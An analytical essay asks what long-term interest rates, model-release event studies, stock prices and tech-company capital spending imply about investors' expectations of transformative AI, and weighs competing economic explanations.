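*Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the economist Tyler Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution, makes a different objection. According to the post, economic growth can give people more of what they already buy, or it can let them buy things that didn't exist before. The interest-rate argument works well for the first kind of growth, because someone who already has ten cars gains little from another. But suppose AI developed a treatment that cost $500,000 and added 40 healthy years to a person's life. People who expected this might save more than they do now, because their money could later buy something much better than anything on sale today.

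The value of *m* captures the difference. The table gives the effect on a 30-year yield of a 20% chance of an AI boom.

| Value of a dollar after the boom, compared with no boom | Change in the 30-year yield |
|---|---|
| Almost nothing | +0.74 points |
| Half as much | +0.35 points |
| The same | none |
| Twice as much | −0.61 points |

Chow and colleagues accept the point in principle. They cite work by the economist Philip Trammell showing that new goods can keep an extra dollar valuable however rich people become, in which case expecting a boom would not change real rates. The same would be true if people cared only about how much they consumed compared with their neighbours and AI enriched everyone equally. Fear of extinction would still raise rates in both cases. So low rates are better evidence that investors don't expect extinction than that they don't expect a boom, even though the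 historical evidence is mostly about growth.

The effect on interest rates also depends on who expects to get rich. If only a few people in Silicon Valley expect to gain, everybody else may go on saving as before. Chow and colleagues reply that asset prices roughly reflect an average of investors weighted by wealth, so the newly rich would dominate that average, and that growth of 30% could not happen without benefiting the whole economy. The first reply assumes that the people who gain from AI also set the price of safe bonds. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model with differing investors in which rates can fall even though growth rises sharply.

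### Why not look at stock prices?

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish consider it futile to extract AI timelines from the share prices of AI companies, even though these have risen enormously. Hope about AI raises share prices, but fear that it will kill everyone lowers them, because shares would then be worthless. Interest rates are easier to interpret because both hope and fear raise them.

Even without any fear of extinction, faster growth can make shares cheaper. A share is worth its future dividends, discounted at the rate investors could earn elsewhere. If dividends grow at *g* forever and the discount rate is *r*, the price is the coming year's dividend divided by r − g. With r = ρ + γg, this becomes

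price / dividend = 1 / (ρ + (γ − 1)g)

If γ is 1, growth cancels out and the ratio stays at 100 with ρ at 1%, however fast the economy grows. If γ is 2, raising growth from 1.8% to 30% cuts the ratio from 36 to about 3, because the discount rate rises by twice as much as growth. If γ is below 1, faster growth makes shares more valuable. Economists disagree about which side of 1 it lies on. (One sentence in the 2023 draft states this condition the wrong way round, though the example that follows it is right.)

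Individual companies' share prices raise further problems. The company that builds transformative AI may not be publicly traded, as OpenAI was not when Chow and colleagues wrote. Its owners may also not keep the profits. OpenAI had then promised to cap its investors' returns, a government might seize the technology, and competition could pass most of the gains on to consumers. Similarly, an investor who correctly expected cars to succeed could still have lost money on car makers' shares bought in 1900.

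One reader suggested comparing AI companies with other companies, which removes one of the problems because the same discount rate applies to both. But the same reader pointed out that nobody knows what a company like Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI systems run on, would be worth if investors expected no AI boom. The comparison could show that investors expect AI to be very profitable, but not whether they expect it to change the world.

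Spending by technology companies may be more revealing than interest rates. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) starts from the $380 billion that the five largest American technology firms invested in 2025 and forecasts that they would spend about twice as much in 2026. The firms risk bankruptcy unless profits grow to match. The paper calculates that a boom would have to make the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive to justify the spending. This is compatible with the seemingly far less optimistic outlook implied by the bond market, because one sector could become that much more productive without making the average saver rich enough to stop saving.

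### Could anyone correct a wrong price?

The argument also depends on bond prices reflecting what well-informed people believe. According to the efficient market hypothesis, prices already reflect available information, so nobody can reliably profit from it. The usual reason for believing this is that anyone who spots a mispricing can profit by trading until it disappears. Chow and colleagues therefore ask what someone who knew that AI was coming could do.

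One option is to bet on rising rates by selling borrowed long-term bonds and buying them back later at a lower price. Private investors hold about $17 trillion of US government bonds. If rates rose by three percentage points, these bonds would lose about 12% of their value, or $2 trillion, and slightly more than half of this loss would fall on bonds maturing in more than ten years. From this, Chow and colleagues estimate that investors who are right could make $1 trillion. They mention that Christiano has written publicly about betting against 30-year government bonds.

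They estimate that a fund holding bonds with an average of 20 years to run would lose 60% of its value, and that an individual betting against the fund would gain that full amount. This approximation works best for small changes. A single payment due in 20 years would lose 45% of its value.

The other option is to borrow at today's rates and spend the money before AI arrives, for example on AI safety research. As in Caplan's bets, the pessimist gets the money first and repays only if the world survives. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that everyone will be dead next year would gain from borrowing at any rate below 100%.

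These trades are most attractive to people who are nearly sure that AI is close. Suppose an investor correctly believes there is a 20% chance of extinction within 30 years, while market prices reflect none. She thinks a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years is worth 20% less than its price. But if she bets that the price will fall and interest rates drop by one percentage point, the bond gains 35%, and she may have to close her position at a loss. Rational investors can therefore leave a moderate mistake uncorrected for years, much like the traders who saw no point in correcting a prediction market that resolves far in the future.

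Critics objected that even an investor who is confident that AI will arrive soon has no reason to bet on it. She would have to tie up capital until the price corrected, and the profit would be worth having only if it came well before AI made money useless. If AI arrives in 2036 and other investors notice in 2033, she has three years to spend her winnings, but if they notice in the final week, she has too little time. She couldn't count on selling the position early, because potential buyers would make the same calculation. On this view, she would do better to spend more now, on holidays for example. But one person's spending doesn't move world interest rates. Tens of millions of people might have to save less, in which case the yield would reflect the expectations of prosperous savers more than those of the best-informed investors.

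Chow and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argued that a bet on rates fails only if AI takes over so suddenly that the market has no time to react, and that anyone who relies on this must also doubt that investors are good at looking ahead. But investors' foresight is exactly what is in dispute, so this answer shows what the critics have to believe without showing that it's false. Their argument for borrowing is stronger, since a loan spent today pays off even if the market never reacts. The benefit still depends on what the borrower can do with the money, though, and as Caplan's bets showed, few people can borrow large sums for decades at the government's rate.

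Another objection is that believers own too little to move interest rates much. Chow and colleagues suggest, as a crude approximation, that prices reflect investors' beliefs weighted by wealth. Suppose people with 1% of the world's wealth think there is a 50% chance that AI will make money worthless within 30 years, and everyone else thinks there is no chance. The weighted average is 0.5%, which raises the 30-year yield by less than 0.02 percentage points. Believers could have a larger effect by borrowing or by managing other people's money. But a commenter familiar with the trading firm Jane Street said that it doesn't make multi-year bets on interest rates, and that an employee who wanted to would have to leave and raise hundreds of millions of dollars elsewhere.

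Chow and colleagues reply that professional investors are unlikely to pass up so many billions in profit. A commenter on their appendix about stocks doubts that professionals have the right incentive. The commenter argues that fund managers are paid to earn more for clients by picking better shares, not to work out whether the chance of doom is 1% or 10% and advise clients to spend their savings. If so, the prices of shares relative to one another should be more accurate than prices that depend on how much investors decide to save.

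Some readers thought that traders don't think about transformative AI. One predicted that a search through trading firms' internal messages would find almost no discussion of how AI timelines affect interest rates, and argued that prices can't reflect an idea no trader has considered. Others answered that the arguments are public and that investors have a strong incentive to look for important possibilities they have missed. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, had already justified its spending on technology firms partly by predicting transformative AI. In March 2026 Halperin acknowledged that people in San Francisco were committing tens of billions of dollars and their own careers to such beliefs, but still sided with the market about the next five to ten years.

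Chow and colleagues cite two famous cases as evidence that market prices reflect new information. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded, investors seem to have identified the responsible supplier before investigators released any definitive information. In 1954, after the first hydrogen bomb tests became public, shares in lithium producers rose by 461%. The economist Armen Alchian inferred from this that the bombs contained lithium, which was secret. These cases are impressive, but in both the event had already happened and the affected companies were obvious. Bond investors have to judge an event that may be decades away, and bond prices also depend on many other things.

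Commenters preferred a more recent case, the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, but disagreed about what it showed. American share prices levelled off in January 2020 and began to crash on 20 February. One reader recalled that on 6 February people she knew were discussing what to stockpile, and saw this as a clear failure of the market. Another defended the market, noting that 21 February was the first day that at least three countries besides China each confirmed ten or more new cases. Before that, containment still seemed possible. In a mid-January forecasting tournament among people who pride themselves on their rationality, only one participant thought deaths would probably exceed 10,000.

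On either account, the market reacted at most a few weeks late. A similar delay would hardly matter for AI if investors had years to react, but it would matter a lot if the decisive evidence came only shortly before AI transformed the economy. Investors were also late even though they could have looked up earlier pandemics that resembled this one, and they have no precedent as close for AI.

The later rise in interest rates doesn't settle the argument. At the end of 2022, when the real rate was 1.6%, someone who bet against a 30-year bond that pays only at maturity would have gained roughly 23% after inflation by March 2026, before costs. But Halperin attributes the rise since the pandemic mainly to monetary policy and the fight against inflation. So a believer in short timelines could have made money from the trade for reasons unrelated to AI.

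How far low rates should move a forecast therefore depends on how likely investors would be to notice in time that transformative AI was coming. Suppose that rates would certainly be low if it were not coming by 2040, and that if it were, they would be low only if investors had not yet noticed. Anna starts with a 60% forecast that it is coming by then. If she thinks investors would have had a 90% chance of noticing by now, low rates should cut her forecast to 13%. With a 50% chance, her forecast should fall to 43%, and with a 10% chance, only to 57%. A chance as low as 10% has become harder to defend, since Andrews and Farboodi find that bond yields move around the release of new AI models, though they fall rather than rise.

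## How bond yields moved when new models were released

We can learn little about AI from the level of long-term interest rates, because nobody knows what the level would be without AI. A change over a few weeks is easier to interpret, since ageing populations and most other slow influences on rates hardly change in that time. If yields repeatedly move in the same direction around dates when investors learn something about AI, AI is a plausible cause. Economists call this an event study.

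Andrews and Farboodi ran one on the major models that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI released between November 2022 and December 2025. There were 30 release dates, including one on which GPT-4 and the first Claude both came out. Long-term US government yields fell around these dates, on average by more than ten basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. If new models made investors expect either faster growth or a greater danger of extinction, the standard argument says that yields should have risen. In MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*, an article about an earlier version with 15 releases, Andrews said he had found the fall "very, very surprising". (The article also reports that bond prices fell, when in fact they rose.)

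### Could the fall be chance?

Andrews and Farboodi compared yields 15 trading days before each release with yields 15 trading days after it, then repeated the comparison with 30 days on each side. They started before the release because some outsiders see new models early. METR, for example, received a version of GPT-4.5 a week before the public did. Sixteen of the 30 release dates were in 2025, so many of these periods overlap. The researchers therefore estimated a separate effect for each day before and after a release, and added the effects together on days that fell within the periods around several releases.

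Bond yields move for many reasons, so 30 dates chosen at random would also show some average change. A permutation test draws random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and repeats this 5,000 times to see how often chance produces a movement as large as the real one. It assumes that companies don't time their releases in response to each other, which is doubtful, since three of the release dates fall within one week of November 2025. A time-shift test drops that assumption. It keeps the real dates and their spacing but shifts the whole history of yields backwards or forwards by up to 199 trading days. It needs data from long after each release, so it leaves out the eight dates after early July 2025.

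Each test gives a p-value, the chance of seeing a movement at least this large if releases had no effect and the test's other assumptions held. The researchers examined many maturities, and some of them would look impressive by luck, so they also calculated p-values that correct for this:

| Test | 15 days on each side | 30 days on each side |
|---|---|---|
| Random dates | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| Shifted yields | 0.080 | 0.150 |

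Only one of the four p-values is below 0.05, the usual threshold. The researchers' rule is that someone with no reason to prefer either period should double the smaller p-value in each row, which gives 0.078 and 0.16. Yields mostly began to fall 10 to 15 days before a release, which is a reason to prefer the shorter period, but that reason comes from the same data. So the results make an effect more likely but don't come close to proving one.

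The fall in yields does not depend on any single date. The most obvious concern was 14 March 2023, when GPT-4 and Claude were released four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, but the results are similar without it. At long maturities, the results also hold when the researchers control for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news. Without certain pairs or trios of dates, yields still fall, but the result is no longer statistically significant.

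### Sorting the releases by Metaculus forecasts

A new model can impress or disappoint investors. To tell the difference, Andrews and Farboodi looked at the Metaculus question on "general" AI, which requires an AI to assemble a model car. The median forecast date moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of 13.

The fall in yields came almost entirely from the 17 releases with good news about progress. For these, the corrected p-values are 0.007 and 0.040 with random dates, and 0.030 and 0.120 with shifted yields. For the other 13, none is below 0.7. A significant result in only one group doesn't prove that the groups differ, so it helps that the researchers also compared the releases one by one. The more the Metaculus date moved forward, the more yields tended to fall, with a rank correlation of 0.59 for 20-year Treasuries over the shorter period. Over the longer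 period the correlation was only 0.17, which could easily be chance.

This analysis uses Metaculus forecasts to interpret investors' behaviour, but the two groups may have been watching different things. A model that writes excellent software might matter a great deal to investors but hardly affect a forecast that depends on robots. Metaculus forecasters have no money at stake and may react late. Their median forecast also drifts to later dates when nothing happens, so some of the 13 supposed disappointments may just have been uneventful.

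If yields fall when progress is faster than expected, they should rise when it is slower, but they didn't rise around the 13 releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases were not really bad news. Metaculus also has a question on whether human-level AI will exist before 2040, and its probability rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the 17 releases and by 0.5 points around the 13. The explanation is reasonable but has little evidence behind it, because the probability had passed 95% by autumn 2023 and hardly moved after that.

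### Lower growth, or less chance of an extreme

If one typical saver sets bond prices, yields can fall because she expects slower growth, becomes less certain about growth, or sees less chance of extinction or abundance. Andrews and Farboodi estimated that the average AI model release lowered the real interest rate for lending more than ten years ahead by 0.098 percentage points. Greater uncertainty would have lowered rates more at longer horizons, but they found no such pattern.

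The remaining explanations are changes in expected growth and in the chance of an extreme outcome. If a one-percentage-point change in expected growth moves the real rate by two points, as the researchers assume, the average release lowered expected yearly growth by 0.049 points. If growth expectations didn't change, the average release instead lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points.

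Each number is small, but over 30 releases they would have added up to a cut of 1.47 points a year in expected growth, which is most of the growth Americans normally expect, or a cut of 2.93 points in the yearly chance of extinction or abundance. A 20% chance of either extreme within 30 years adds only 0.74 points to a yield, so investors who started with that estimate would have lowered it to zero after seven or eight releases. To keep lowering it through all 30, they must have started with an estimate of about 59%.

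The total is also suspicious because, if investors are rational, their good and bad surprises should roughly cancel out over many releases. Perhaps AI did surprise investors in the same direction for three years. If not, part of the average fall was luck, or something other than beliefs about AI moved yields.

Comparing ordinary Treasury bonds, which pay a fixed number of dollars, with inflation-linked ones partly tests the extinction reading. Extinction would make both kinds worthless, so if investors had only become less worried about it, ordinary and inflation-linked bonds due on the same date would have risen in price by the same percentage. But the ordinary bonds rose more at maturities of about nine years and longer. Something else must have changed too, and lower expected inflation is the obvious candidate.

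### When the gains go to somebody else

A model based on a typical saver may be misleading. Suppose workers hold most of the safe bonds and now account for 70% of total consumption. AI might triple total consumption but cut the workers' share to 15%. They would then consume about a third less than before, and an extra dollar would be worth roughly 1.6 times as much to them (with γ at 1). If workers set the price of bonds, a 20% chance of this within 30 years would lower the 30-year yield by 0.35 points. An economist who looked only at total consumption would predict a rise of 0.48 points.

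Caleb Maresca's 2026 model works similarly. In the version whose abstract appeared on Marginal Revolution, AI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The basic formula, with impatience at 1%, would have given a rate of about 12%. The equity premium, the extra return investors expect from shares over safe bonds, grows from 6% to more than 20%. According to Andrews and Farboodi, this happens because AI moves wealth towards people who own risky assets, while the people who price safe bonds may lose income. But shareholders who expected such returns would want to borrow from the workers at nearly zero interest, which would push the safe rate back up. The result therefore requires risk or borrowing limits to hold them back.

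Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, gets a similar result from saving. Rich households save a larger share of their income than others do, so if AI makes the owners of capital richer, total saving rises and pushes interest rates down. Lower rates then support high share prices and further investment, which make the owners richer again. Unlike the explanation based on workers, this one doesn't require anyone to become poorer. A loss of confidence can also reverse the process and cause a self-fulfilling crash.

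Small changes in such models can reverse the answer. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) had concluded a year earlier that expecting AI should raise interest rates sharply. In that model, AI takes over all human work on the day it arrives, and each household's share of the income from this work depends on how much capital it owns at that moment, not counting money it has lent. Households therefore compete to own capital, and they lend only if a high return makes up for the share of income they lose. The table shows real interest rates in the model's first year when households believe each of two timelines.

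| Timeline and sharing rule | 1-year rate | 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's dates, income shared equally | 3.1% | 7.2% |
| Cotra's dates, income shared by wealth | 9.9% | 12.2% |
| Metaculus dates, income shared equally | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Metaculus dates, income shared by wealth | 16.3% | 12.5% |

The actual 30-year real rate was 2.75% in March 2026, far below all of these, so either most savers don't hold such timelines or they don't behave like the households in the model. The second is certainly true, since these households begin by saving about 80% of what the economy produces when income is divided according to wealth, which Maresca admits is extreme. All households in the 2025 model also start with the same wealth, so their efforts to get ahead cancel out and nobody ends up behind. The 2026 model gets low rates from the opposite assumption, that some people gain from AI and others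 don't.

### Safer government debt

All these models treat Treasury bonds as perfectly safe, but investors may no longer do so. *America's Risky Debt* (Lustig, 2026) argues that the extra price investors pay for the safety of Treasuries has shrunk, and that bond prices fall on bad news about the government's finances. If so, news that points to faster growth should put downward pressure on yields, because faster growth would greatly improve those finances.

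Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, calculate how much the federal budget gains from faster growth. When growth speeds up, tax revenue rises slightly faster than the economy because people move into higher tax brackets. Spending on health care for the old depends mainly on how many people turn 65. By the Congressional Budget Office's rules of thumb, mandatory spending rises by only about eight cents for each dollar of revenue that faster growth adds, and falls by about the same amount for each dollar lost to slower growth.

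They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of yearly productivity growth would raise the value of the government's debt, now about $32 trillion, by $1.3 trillion. Yields would fall by about 70 basis points if investors took all of this into account. With half a point of extra growth, debt would reach 124% of GDP in 2055 instead of 172%. These estimates already allow for growth raising real interest rates in the usual way.

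This reading makes the size of the fall much less puzzling. Kung and colleagues estimate that the ten-year yield fell by an average of nine basis points over 15 days, across 17 releases. If yields fall 70 basis points for every tenth of a point of expected growth, the average release would have raised expected growth by only 0.013 points, and all 17 together by about 0.2. That is a believable change of opinion, in the direction admirers of AI would expect.

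The calculation is rough, though. The same post gives the fall in yields for a tenth of a point as both 70 and 101 basis points, and it quotes two figures for how strongly revenue responds to growth. All of the debt's present value comes from budget surpluses after 2055, since the forecast total before then is negative. Congress might also give the money away, as it did when the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 used up the surpluses of the late 1990s within a couple of years.

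Andrews and Farboodi looked for signs of this effect elsewhere and found few. A credit default swap pays out if a borrower defaults, so its price should fall when the borrower becomes safer. The price of five-year swaps on US government debt mostly followed its usual path around releases. This is only weak evidence against the fiscal reading, because a government that can print dollars is more likely to let inflation shrink its debts than to default on them, and these swaps don't insure against inflation.

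### Open and closed models

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. The companies in the main sample keep the weights of their flagship models secret, while Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek have mostly published theirs, so anybody can download and modify the models. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) repeated the event study with 24 closed models and 23 open ones, measuring yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 trading days after.

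| | 30-year Treasury yield | 30-year inflation-linked yield |
|---|---|---|
| Closed releases | down 13 to 18 basis points | down 7 to 10 |
| Open releases | up 11 to 15 | up 7 to 9 |
| Difference | 27 to 30 | 15 to 18 |

The difference between the two kinds of release has the strongest statistical support of these results, with a p-value below 0.01 for ordinary Treasuries. The evidence for a rise around open releases is weaker, with p-values of 0.04 to 0.08, and in some of the other tests the rise is indistinguishable from the general trend. When Björkegren pooled all the releases, the average effect was close to zero. Adding up the midpoints of the ranges gives a total fall of about 3.7 points for the closed releases and 0.7 points for all releases. The small combined total would remove most of the puzzle about size, because investors' beliefs need not have changed much overall.

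Björkegren also tested other explanations for the contrast. Open models tend to be less capable, and many come from China, but neither capability nor nationality accounted for the difference. The direction in which the Metaculus forecast moved did not account for it either, which counts against Andrews and Farboodi's explanation. Adding 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek to their own analysis weakened the statistical evidence, but yields still fell mainly around releases that brought the Metaculus date forward. The two papers agree about closed models but differ on what else matters, and with so few releases, either pattern could fade as more data come in.

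If the contrast is real, it fits the idea that yields depend on who gains from AI. A closed model might bring large profits to one company and its shareholders, as in Maresca's later economic model and Caballero's. An open model lets many firms compete, so more of the benefit could reach ordinary savers, who would then have less reason to save. Björkegren suggests another possibility, that open models encourage many smaller firms to borrow and invest. The fiscal explanation fits less well, because faster growth should help the Treasury whether the model is open or closed.

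### Borrowing to build data centres

Investment can raise yields even if savers' beliefs about AI stay the same. De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls (2026) point out in *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates* that companies are selling long-term bonds to pay for data centres. Buyers who already own plenty of long-term debt will want a higher yield to take on more. Good news about AI should lead to more such borrowing, so this effect works against the fall in yields that Andrews and Farboodi found.

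It may have become more important since their sample ended. In May 2026 the ordinary 30-year Treasury yield reached its highest level since 2007, which analysts partly attributed to AI investment, according to Metrobank's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market*. Fortune (2026) reports market analyst Ed Yardeni's argument that demand for AI companies' bonds was strong enough to draw money away from government bonds, so the extra borrowing raised Treasury yields. Karoui, in *AI Financing Needs Do Not Override Cyclical Drivers of Yield*, attributes the rise since late February far more to changing expectations about policy than to AI financing. Under either explanation, people who believe in short timelines can't treat the higher yields of 2026 as a sign that savers now agree with them.

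### What companies' spending implies

Companies building data centres have shown their expectations more directly, through their spending. Wachter and Wachter report that capital spending by five large technology firms is forecast to reach $755 billion in 2026, up from $155 billion in 2022. They assume that each firm keeps building until another data centre would add no profit, so its spending reveals how much profit it expects. From this, they infer a boom that makes the AI sector 2.7 times as productive.

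To turn this into a growth forecast, Wachter and Wachter also need to know how likely the boom is, which they can't infer from spending alone. They assume a 50% chance in each of 2028 and 2029, and consider scenarios that match the range of industry forecasts. They find that GDP would grow by an additional 5 to 58 percentage points by 2030, with AI making up between 8% and 39% of the economy. Expected long-term growth is about 7% a year. As Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* notes, the spending is good evidence of what AI firms believe, but the conclusions also depend on assumptions about market power and the odds of a boom.

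In their model the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point, even though expected growth more than triples. Bond investors could therefore share the companies' optimism without it being visible in yields.

People can buy AI shares out of fear as well as optimism, so share prices don't necessarily show this optimism more clearly than bond yields do. Andrews and Farboodi cite Andrew Chen's *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), which gives such fear as one reason why progress in AI might raise share prices. Suppose a translator sees a 10% chance that AI will halve her income, which would make a dollar worth twice as much to her. An AI share will pay $200 if that happens and $50 if it doesn't, or $65 on average. Ignoring interest, the share is worth 0.1 × 2 × $200 + 0.9 × $50 = $85 to her, whereas a safe bond paying $65 would be worth only $71.50. She will pay more for the share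 because it pays most if her income falls. If many people do the same, high prices for AI shares partly reflect demand for insurance, and the shares will earn less on average than their risk would normally justify.

### Telling the explanations apart

Several different beliefs could produce the same fall in Treasury yields. Some also imply movements in other prices, which researchers have already checked or could check.

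| What investors might conclude from good AI news | Another price to look at | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Slower growth for everyone | Claims on future dividends should lose value relative to bonds | Not examined |
| Less chance of extinction or abundance | Ordinary and inflation-linked bonds due on the same date should gain equally | Ordinary bonds gained more at long maturities |
| Most gains go to shareholders | AI shares should rise | Nvidia and the S&P 500 mostly followed their usual paths |
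| US government debt is safer | Insurance against US default should get cheaper | Five-year contracts mostly followed their usual path |

The extinction reading is the weakest, since it fails this comparison on its own and requires investors to be implausibly worried to begin with. The lack of movement in share prices counts against both Maresca's later model and Caballero's, but it doesn't rule out either one, because share prices are so volatile that a real effect of a few percent could go unnoticed across 30 releases. Investors may also hold several of these beliefs at once, in which case the effects on yields would add up.

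Yields on other governments' bonds could better distinguish between the explanations. If AI news lowers American yields because it helps the US budget, yields should fall much less in a country with little debt. If the reason is that the rich will save more, yields should fall wherever the rich invest. Returns on AI shares over the next decade will also help. Maresca's later model implies that they should be very high on average, to reward investors for the risk, while Chen's argument about insurance implies that they should be low.

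The most useful price for settling a dispute about timelines would be the interest rate for lending between two future dates, such as 2035 and 2036, which anyone can calculate from the yields of bonds that mature in those years. If investors expected AI to change the economy around 2035, news about AI should mostly affect rates from then on. Farboodi inferred from the earlier sample that investors expect the effects in a few years, because short-term yields had hardly moved. In the newer results, however, yields on inflation-linked bonds fell most at short maturities around the 17 releases with good news. Neither side can therefore get a usable date from bond prices yet.
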